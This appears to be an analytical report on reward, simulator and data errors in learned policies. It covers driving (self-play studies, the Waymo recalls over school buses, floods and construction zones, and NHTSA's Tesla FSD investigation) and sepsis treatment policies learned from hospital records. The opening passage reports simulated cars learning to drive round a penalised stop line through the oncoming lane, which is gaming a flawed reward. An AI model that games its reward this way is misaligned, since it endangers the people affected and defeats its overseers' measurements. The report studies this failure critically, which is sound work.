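Self-play avoids errors in recorded human actions, but the reward can still be wrong. Sisask and colleagues trained policies on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, and penalised cars for crossing a stop line while the light was red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected in the CARLA simulator. Most of the others were counted because CARLA records a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it is fully in the junction.

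They also gave no penalty for passing stop signs, because their map didn't distinguish them from yield signs. The policy usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. In 14 per cent of the 117 violations they watched, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. On CARLA's standard test routes, their best policy had a driving score of 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had never trained on CARLA's maps, so the reward is only one possible reason for the gap.

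### Errors in the simulator's own traffic

A policy can also learn the habits of the simulated drivers. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested self-play policies against other kinds of traffic. Collisions caused by the policy were close to zero when copies of the policy drove the other cars. They were about ten times as frequent when the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple set of rules for staying in lane and keeping a safe gap. Training for longer, up to 100 billion steps, didn't eliminate the difference.

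Replayed traffic has the opposite problem, because the recorded drivers behave like humans but ignore the car under test. They may hit it from behind, or drive on as if it had given way. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained against replays caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replayed scenes, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent when copies of the same policy drove the other cars. A low collision rate in one kind of traffic is therefore weak evidence that a policy will rarely collide in another.

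Some tests hardly require interaction with other road users. On a widely used benchmark based on the nuPlan dataset, Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions scored 92 out of 100, while a self-play policy scored 67. On interPlan, which adds unusual and harder situations, both scored about 42. Distelzweig and colleagues' own benchmark doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs.

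Collision rates per scene can also make a policy look safer than it is. A rate of 0.7 per cent in nine-second scenes is one collision in about 21 minutes of driving. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a human rate of one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco, or about 1,240 hours at 20 kilometres per hour. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because many of the simulated contacts are slight and some are almost unavoidable, but the gap is too large for these scores to show that a policy is safe enough for the road.

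*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also lists debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting among the things its simulator can't represent. More realistic scenes don't fully solve this problem. *SimScale* (2025), which mixes simulated driving with real logs, warns that unrealistic images and differences between simulated and real rare cases could create risks.

If developers build the simulator from the same logs that trained the policy, it can contain the same errors as the training data. A parked car with no box in the log is also missing from the simulation, so the policy can drive through the space without a penalty. Similarly, replayed cars would appear to cross on red wherever the traffic signals in the Waymo data were left unrepaired. A closed-loop test can't detect errors that it shares with the training data, so they may go unnoticed until they cause the kind of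 failure on real roads that leads to a recall.

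## Driving failures in public service: recalls and investigations

### How far deployed planners are learned

Waymo trains its driving policy partly by reinforcement learning. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a simulator in which the policy receives rewards or penalties for its actions, and a program called the Critic, which searches recordings of Waymo's driverless cars for poor driving. Waymo generates a better alternative for each event the Critic flags and adds it to the training data. The company once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless cars have now covered far more miles than those drivers did.

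The Critic's mistakes can therefore get into the training data. Waymo adds no correction when the Critic misses a bad manoeuvre, and may add a false one when it flags a good manoeuvre. Waymo adapts the policy, the simulator and the Critic from one large model, so all three may have the same weaknesses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company also labels data automatically before retraining. Neither post gives error rates for the Critic or the labels, or the shares of reinforcement learning and imitation in the training.

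The policy uses detailed maps as an input, and a separate program checks every path it proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this program, which also uses machine learning, a "hard backstop". When a car does something dangerous, the policy may have proposed a bad path, but the checking program also failed to reject it.

Much less is public about Tesla. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing end-to-end systems, in which neural networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The article is based on an interview with a Waymo executive and doesn't cover whether any of the three companies uses reinforcement learning. Nuro's method, described earlier, combines imitation with reinforcement learning, but it comes from a 2024 research paper, and the company's vehicles may run something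 different today.

### What Waymo reported about three recalls

A company that recalls vehicles in the United States reports the defect on a form to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. The form has a space for the cause, which Waymo left blank for all three recalls in the table. For an earlier recall, over collisions with gates and chains, the entry for the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* is "NR". Any explanation of the causes has to come from Waymo's descriptions of the defects and of its response.

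| Recall | Vehicles | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 | NHTSA opened a query into the update in November 2026 |
| Entering flooded roads (spring 2026) | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, from 20 April 2026 | Final remedy still in development in May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | Restrictions on freeway driving | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 |

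### School buses

Drivers in the United States have to wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm for children to get on or off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that some of its cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, and afterwards it sometimes treated a waiting car as being in the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

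The direct cause was a wrong prediction combined with a wrong priority. Waymo's predictions come from a learned model, so new training data or a change to the model's design may have introduced the prediction error. The priority could be a hand-written rule or something the policy learned from its rewards. Scarce data is not the obvious explanation for either, because Waymo's records of school buses presumably didn't become scarcer in August. But having few examples of stopped buses might explain why Waymo's tests missed the problem before the release.

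The update was meant to stop the system from prioritizing moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo didn't report whether this required retraining. The Austin school district instead asked Waymo to stop operating its cars while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, cited this request in an email to Waymo and asked whether the company would comply.

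One incident after the update had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, states that the worker replied "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

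The worker's answer was a false input at run time, and the training data may have contained no errors. If Waymo later used such answers as labels, this one would add a false label to the training data, but the investigators don't address that possibility. They have not yet determined a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

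Most of the incidents happened after the update, so it didn't remove every cause. This doesn't prove that the failure rate stayed the same, because the first known event was only eight weeks before Waymo finished the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. Waymo's reply covers only citations, and a car can pass a bus without getting one.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The incident happened in San Antonio during severe weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

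Scarce data is a more plausible cause here. Human drivers usually avoid deep water, so logs probably contain few cars approaching it at speed and even fewer entering it. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness doesn't seem to have come from one faulty release.

The car detected the water, so the failure lay in its estimate of the danger or in its response. It may have misjudged the depth, which is a perception problem. Waymo said the defect was limited to "higher speed roadways", where stopping is dangerous, so the system may have given too much weight to the risk of a rear-end collision. A hand-written rule to slow down for water would produce the same behaviour even if the training data were perfect.

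As its first remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The Los Angeles Times called this an interim software update, but Waymo described only the restrictions in its report to NHTSA. Transport Topics reported that Waymo also temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio.

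A restriction works quickly and doesn't require anyone to know the cause. But it leaves the policy unchanged, so a car that meets an unexpected flood may still drive into it. It also keeps the cars from recording more examples of flooded roads, so Waymo would have to get those examples from simulation or from human drivers.

### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

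According to Waymo, the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A perception model might fail to recognise a zone because its training data included too few unusual cone layouts, or because labellers missed cones in the recordings. If the system recognised the zone but ranked another hazard as more serious, the fault was in the planner's priorities. Waymo didn't specify how many of the events involved each fault.

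Outdated maps are another, simpler possible explanation for the Phoenix incidents. The closures were planned, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars off the ramps even if they couldn't read the signs. Waymo's remedy included a better way to identify planned construction zones in advance and more ability for remote workers to help a car that had entered one.

The software update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Retraining is the most likely way Waymo improved recognition, but the company didn't say how it did so. Because the update changed several things at once, its success wouldn't show which one had caused the failures.

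### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek, an engineering analysis is usually the last stage before the regulator closes a case or pushes for a recall.

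The investigation concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. The suspected defect is in a program that should detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the program didn't detect the problem or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses. In these, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

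In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla about the data used to train two versions of the warning program (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked how large the datasets were, when Tesla expanded them, and how many examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also requested ten random examples of each condition that should trigger a warning. Tesla's answers could show whether the datasets had few examples of the conditions present in the crashes, which outsiders can't otherwise determine.

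The letter also covers several other possible causes:

- **Sensors.** Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. If glare hides a car from the camera, correct labels can't restore the missing information. NHTSA asked for material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".
- **Thresholds.** A program that needs stronger evidence before it reacts will brake less often for no reason, but it will also miss more real problems. NHTSA asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking had this effect.
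- **Warnings.** In 2024, Tesla changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver might miss the new version even if the program detects the problem in time.

The program at issue is a detector, so a shortage of foggy training examples would be a supervised learning problem and wouldn't show that a policy trained by reinforcement learning had failed.

The mileage of Tesla's fleet doesn't show how many examples the company selected for training or labelled correctly. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla says the fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes (about 206 million a day) and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare". NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common. With a fleet this large, failures in these conditions are less likely to come from a lack of raw footage than from a lack of labelled examples,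 a limit of the cameras or a badly chosen threshold.

Tesla told NHTSA that, because of "internal data and labeling limitations", it couldn't consistently identify crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported them. These limitations concern crash records, so they are not evidence of wrong labels in the training data. They could still affect training indirectly, because developers can't add a crash to the training data if they don't know that it happened.

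Tesla began work on an update to the warning program in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also cites Tesla's April 2025 statement that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the effect of glare. If that is correct, it suggests that image processing was part of the problem, though better processing could also compensate for a poorly trained detector.

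Electrek reports a separate investigation into 58 incidents in which FSD broke traffic laws, such as by running red lights. Wrong signal labels like those in Waymo's public dataset could teach a policy to run red lights, but a car could also run one because its system failed to detect the light.

### What would show that the data were at fault

The company would have to add or correct the relevant examples, retrain the system without changing anything else, and test both versions in the same situations. Zhu and Kang did this for database queries. Waymo and Tesla have the recordings to do it for driving, but none of their accounts of these failures includes such a comparison.

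A successful repair is weaker evidence of what caused a failure, because engineers can make up for missing examples with a hand-written rule and sometimes for a bad rule with more examples. The rarity of an event also doesn't prove that missing data caused the failure. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. Logs contain few such events, but the NHTSA summary that opened the investigation doesn't establish whether a better-trained policy could have stopped in time.

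Regulators don't always ask for the evidence needed to judge whether training data contributed to a failure. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), about school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo for causes, videos and software changes but did not specifically ask for the number or accuracy of its training examples.

### Recall counts and safety figures

A recall can cover many more vehicles than have failed. Waymo's cars run shared software, so a single defect can lead to the recall of almost the entire fleet. The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles, but Waymo's report describes only one car entering water. The number of vehicles recalled also depends on how many cars a company owns and how readily it files a recall.

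Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times the cars encountered a stopped school bus. In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. The 12 school-bus citations fell within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles didn't include a stopped school bus. The rate would be one citation per 1,000 encounters if the cars met 12,000 stopped buses, and one per 100 if they met 1,200. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

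In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, and reported well over 100 million driverless miles. The Los Angeles Times cites Waymo's data from 170 million miles for the claim that its cars are 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians. If this means one-thirteenth as many crashes per mile, the reduction is about 92 per cent. Neither source explains how Waymo accounted for differences in roads and weather between its cars and the human drivers, which matters when the company keeps its cars away from dangerous conditions.

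Even if these figures are right, they reveal little about rare situations. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not increase the number of injuries. A policy can therefore have a very good overall crash record and still handle stopped school buses worse than a human would.

Tesla has also claimed that using FSD makes driving safer. To check this, the regulator would need data on crashes and miles driven with the system on, and it asked Tesla for both in July. If the company can't identify all the crashes, the crash rate will look too low, by 20 per cent if it finds only 80 out of 100.

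## Sepsis treatment: re-analyses of policies learned from hospital records

Several large databases of intensive-care records are open to researchers, who can use them to rebuild a published treatment policy and look up the patients whose records led to a recommendation. Much of this work concerns sepsis, which doctors treat with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure). Doctors disagree about how much fluid and vasopressor a patient should get.

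### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained the best-known of these policies on MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt it from the published code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions. The training has five steps:

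1. Divide each patient's record into four-hour intervals, up to a maximum of 20.
2. Describe the patient in each interval by 47 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Sort these descriptions into 750 clusters of similar ones, and treat each cluster as a state.
3. Sort the treatments into 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level is none, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave.
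4. For each action in each state, count how often the patient moved to each other state, survived for 90 days or died. Leave out actions with fewer than five records in that state.
5. Find the best policy by policy iteration. Start with any policy, calculate the value of every action on the assumption that this policy makes all later decisions, and switch each state to its highest-valued action. Repeat until nothing changes.

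The value of an action is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

where p is the share of patients who moved to s′ after action a in state s, and V(s′) is the value of that next state. The reward r is +100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after a certain dose, 30 per cent of patients survive without passing through another state, 10 per cent die and 60 per cent move to a state worth 20. Ignoring discounting, the dose is worth 30 − 10 + 12 = 32. The calculation is the same for five records as for 500, with no penalty for scarce evidence.

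Komorowski and colleagues tested the policy on records they hadn't used for training, including a second database from many American hospitals. Using importance sampling, they estimated that the policy had a higher value than the doctors' own treatment. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such advice, cites an estimate that models of this kind could reduce mortality from about 13 to about 5 per cent.

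### Why the sickest patients may get too little treatment

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applied a standard algorithm to the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure, which makes little clinical sense.

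Doctors treat nearly all very sick patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The invented figures below show how this can mislead an algorithm. Suppose treatment helps both groups, and only 20 per cent of very sick patients would survive without it.

| Patients | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| Very sick | 900 | 450 (50%) | 2 | 2 (100%) |
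| Both groups | 1,000 | 545 (54.5%) | 902 | 812 (90%) |

If the state doesn't separate the two groups, the algorithm has only the totals in the bottom row, where untreated patients do much better. This is confounding by severity, which happens because sicker patients get more treatment and are also more likely to die.

If the state does separate the groups, the value of withholding treatment from the very sick is estimated from only two patients. They may have been lucky, or they may have received drugs that nobody recorded, like the missing boluses in Raimann and colleagues' study. With no very sick untreated patients in the records, the algorithm's choice depends on its starting values. If every action starts at 0, an action that nobody tried stays at 0 and looks better than a treatment with 40 per cent survival, which is worth −20 on the scale above.

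In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary clustering does mix patients in this way. Some clusters contained both patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, and patients not in shock, although doctors gave the two groups very different vasopressor doses. Giving more weight to the measurements most closely related to treatment, clinical condition and survival made the clusters more uniform, but some mixing remained.

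A limited choice of actions can cause the opposite error. When Gottesman and colleagues let a policy decide only whether to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because intubation was its only way to treat patients who needed more care. The excess disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

### The same records, different policies

The clusters depend partly on chance, because the clustering algorithm starts from random positions. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same data into 100 clusters five times and trained a policy each time. On average, the later policies recommended the same treatment as the first one in 26 per cent of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first policy fell to 14 per cent. Picking one of the 25 possible treatments at random would match the first policy in 4 per cent of cases.

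Neural networks don't need clusters, but their results also depend on design choices. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) varied the data preparation and model design of a deep Q-network for sepsis, and the results were sensitive to these choices in every case examined. When equally reasonable choices lead to different recommended doses, a recommendation is weak evidence that the dose is right for the patient.

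### Inspecting individual patients

Ji and colleagues looked for recommendations that were much more aggressive than usual practice and compared them with the patients' medical notes. One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors most often gave patients in her state about 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The rebuilt AI Clinician recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, even though her notes mentioned signs of fluid in the lungs.

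Doctors had chosen the recommended action only six times in the 632 records of that state, and all six patients survived. With the usual treatment, 148 survived and 13 died, a survival rate of 92 per cent. If the recommended action had the same survival rate, all six patients would survive about 60 per cent of the time, so their survival is almost no evidence that the larger dose is better. A penalty of 1/√n, as in the earlier example of pessimism, would have reversed the choice, because the recommended action would score 100 − 41 = 59 and the usual one 92 − 8 = 84.

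The policy recommended rarely used treatments in many states. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, that action had an average of 6.4 records, compared with 154.5 for the most common action. In 99 of those states, doctors usually gave no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87 and a large dose in 49. Gottesman and colleagues found too little treatment, and Ji and colleagues found too much. Picking the highest of many uncertain estimates can produce both errors, because withholding treatment is rare among the sickest patients and aggressive treatment is rare among stable ones.

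Another patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors had decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulated courses, the model predicted that he would survive for 90 days with little fluid or vasopressor. His state in the model did not seem to reflect the cancer. The reward was also based on survival, while his doctors may already have been aiming for comfort.

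The inspection also revealed an error in the data preparation. If a patient was still in intensive care after the last interval, the code added a direct step to 90-day survival or death. The model therefore overestimated the chance that a stay would end at any earlier point. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors before discharge. Of the training stays that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9 per cent ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8 per cent in the model's simulations. Ji and colleagues suggest that the four-hour intervals contributed to this difference.

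### How few patients carry the estimate

Written as a formula, the importance-sampling estimate described earlier is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_nR_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where N is the number of patients and R_n is the total reward for patient n. The probabilities that the new policy and the doctors would choose the recorded action are π_e and π_b. A policy that recommends exactly one action per state gives every other action a probability of 0. A single disagreement therefore makes the whole product 0, and the patient no longer counts.

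Suppose the doctors follow the new policy's recommendation in 70 per cent of intervals, independently each time. A patient who stays for four intervals has a 24 per cent chance of matching the policy throughout, but one who stays for 13 has only a 1 per cent chance. Of 3,855 patients who each stay for 13 intervals, about 37 would count. If agreement falls to 50 per cent, the expected number is less than one.

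Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. These patients were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout their stay.

Gottesman and colleagues call this number the effective sample size. A common alternative formula also allows for unequal weights:

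$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

If one of the 25 patients has a weight of 20 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size n_eff is 44²/424, or about 4.6. Even with equal weights, recording one death as a survival would raise the estimated survival rate by 4 percentage points.

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. This avoids implausibly large results but introduces bias. In Gottesman and colleagues' tests, one weighted method ranked a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' treatment. Only patients who had received neither matched that policy, and they were less sick to begin with.

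Another method uses a model of the patients to reduce the variance, and its estimates were higher for the learned policy than for the doctors. But the model's overestimates carry over into these estimates. Used alone, the model gave the policy a value as high as 70, on a scale where 50 already meant that nobody died.

### Why matching doses can look beneficial

The other evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. A graph of mortality against the difference between the given and recommended doses is U-shaped, with its lowest point at zero. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three graphs were U-shaped, and the curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable.

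For the no-treatment policy, the graph shows that patients on higher doses die more often, because they are sicker. The other curves look similar because all dose levels below the highest quartile are so close to zero on the graph's scale that recommending one of them is almost the same as recommending no treatment.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) also acknowledge in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that their graph uses each patient's average difference, so someone who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

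### The critique and the reply

The 2019 paper was a reply to *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019). Jeter and colleagues had trained their own model on 5,366 patients from the same database. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs ranked above the doctors' treatment under weighted importance sampling. They also objected that the AI Clinician gave vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure and that four-hour intervals were too long. According to Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Jeter and colleagues suggested that this kind of learning could lead to dangerous advice for the sickest patients, because common treatments get consistently low values while rare ones can get high but unreliable values.

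Komorowski and colleagues replied that others couldn't test whether their results were reproducible by training a different model only on patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. This is a fair point, but Ji and colleagues later used the original code and still found recommendations based on a handful of patients.

Komorowski and colleagues agreed that importance sampling counts only the healthiest patients when it is used to evaluate the no-drug policy. They argued that this doesn't happen with the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave on average. Its score is therefore unlikely to come from untreated patients. The more general problem remains that very few patients may have received treatment that matches a policy throughout, and that those who did tend to have short stays.

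They also reported that the recommended action made up more than 5 per cent of the doctors' choices in 513 of the 750 states. It was rarer in the other 237, nearly a third of the total. To check the model, they simulated patients under the doctors' policy and got an average mortality of 22.47 per cent, against a true 22.5, and an average length of stay of 14.5 intervals, against 14.4. But Ji and colleagues found that the model fitted poorly despite the matching averages, because it produced far too many short stays.

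The second database was messy. According to the reply, it contained more than 10,000 different free-text labels for noradrenaline prescriptions. Komorowski and colleagues excluded hospitals with unreliable records. They conceded that four-hour intervals are coarse and that evaluating a policy on old records is very difficult. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

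### Restrictions, uncertainty and review

The simplest remedy is to restrict the policy to actions that doctors often take. The AI Clinician's minimum of five records per action was too low to prevent the recommendation based on six patients. A higher minimum, or a penalty for scarce evidence, would help with rare actions but not with confounding. In the bottom row of the invented table, for example, the misleading survival rate for untreated patients comes from 902 people, so a penalty of 1/√n would lower it by only about 3 percentage points.

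Gottesman and colleagues also recommend policies that stay close to what doctors already do, because more patients' recorded treatments then match the policy. A policy that gives some probability to several actions also matches more patients, and it lets the clinician choose among those actions.

Liu and colleagues estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw patients at random from the training data, allowing repeats, retrain the value function and do this 100 times. An action's value varies widely between runs if it has few records with different outcomes. For each state, the method divides the 30 possible actions into three groups:

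- Accepted actions, whose values are not significantly below that of the best one.
- Rejected actions, whose values are significantly lower.
- Unobserved actions, which the data can't evaluate.

This gives a clinician more information than a single dose. But the method rejected 69.9 per cent of the doctors' decisions with a stated confidence of 99 per cent, which is hard to believe. Part of the problem is that the test compares the values from the 100 runs, so with enough extra runs even a tiny difference would become significant without data from any more patients. Liu and colleagues also warn that bootstrapping can't detect bias in the data, because every run repeats it.

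Clinicians who review a policy can catch errors that don't show up in the statistics, as they did with the bypass patient. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses experts' ratings of the possible treatments alongside an estimate of the policy's value in held-out patients. Experts can recognise an implausible dose, but they cannot reliably tell which of two plausible doses would save more patients, which is part of the reason for learning a policy.

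The records may also contain little information about which dose is best, even when the database is large. Park and colleagues trained models to predict how sick patients would be 6, 12 or 18 hours later, using data on 33,779 patients. Including the doses that doctors gave barely improved the predictions, and shuffling the doses between patients or setting them all to zero hardly changed the error. Doctors' choices varied, but the variation had little measurable effect on how sick patients became. A better model might find an effect, and the doses could matter at a few critical moments.

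### Heparin after surgery

Newer studies still report large benefits from policies learned from old records. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, trained policies for giving heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to patients with sepsis after surgery. They report that the best policy reduced mortality from 1.83 to 0.74 per cent, but these figures are estimates because no patients were treated according to the policy. Among 1,000 patients, this would mean about seven deaths instead of 18, numbers small enough that a few wrong or unusual records could affect the result.

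The heparin study uses CQL, a pessimistic method, which should help with rarely used doses. But its states consist only of scores for six organ systems. Doctors may withhold heparin from a patient who is bleeding, and bleeding also raises the risk of death. If the scores don't fully reflect the bleeding, heparin will look more beneficial than it is.

### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a stronger attempt. The researchers trained a policy to decide when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor for patients already receiving noradrenaline. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Each hour, the policy chooses whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combines survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure,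 organ function, noradrenaline dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during shock.

The policy would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent of the test patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of noradrenaline, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The policy's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19 per cent lower when doctors acted as the policy would have.

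This design avoids some of the AI Clinician's problems. It has two actions instead of 25, so each has many more records, and 3,186 of the test patients received vasopressin. The results also come from many hospitals. But the policy differs from what clinicians did for most patients, which tends to leave few whose whole treatment matches it. The main article doesn't report an effective sample size. In the smallest test group, 628 patients from the Californian hospitals, the interval for the benefit ran from −48 to 129, so the estimate was almost uninformative.

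The reduction in mortality also depended on choices about the analysis. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths when treatment matched the rule.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 | 0.73–0.91 |
| Adding hospital and unit characteristics (Pittsburgh data) | 0.87 | 0.75–1.01 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79–1.11 |
| Control rule: always start two hours after shock begins | 1.10 | 0.94–1.30 |

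The result was also no longer statistically significant with two-hour intervals, or when every part of the reward had the same weight. But the control rule showed no benefit, as Kalimouttou and colleagues had expected, which suggests that their analysis doesn't make every early start look beneficial.

Confounding by severity remains the main objection. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both matching the rule and surviving by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. By the same formula, risk ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. A patient's underlying condition could plausibly have associations this strong.

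Differences in how the databases record data may matter too. At the start of shock, 57 per cent of the Pittsburgh patients were recorded as being on a ventilator, but only 1 per cent of those in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. At least part of this gap probably comes from how the databases record ventilation, which was one of the policy's inputs.

Clinicians received the study cautiously. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to interpreting such research, notes that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. OVISS reports a larger benefit than these trials suggest, although they didn't test its timing rule, and some subgroup analyses support starting earlier. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes survival mainly to how sick patients were when they started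 the drug, not to the exact timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

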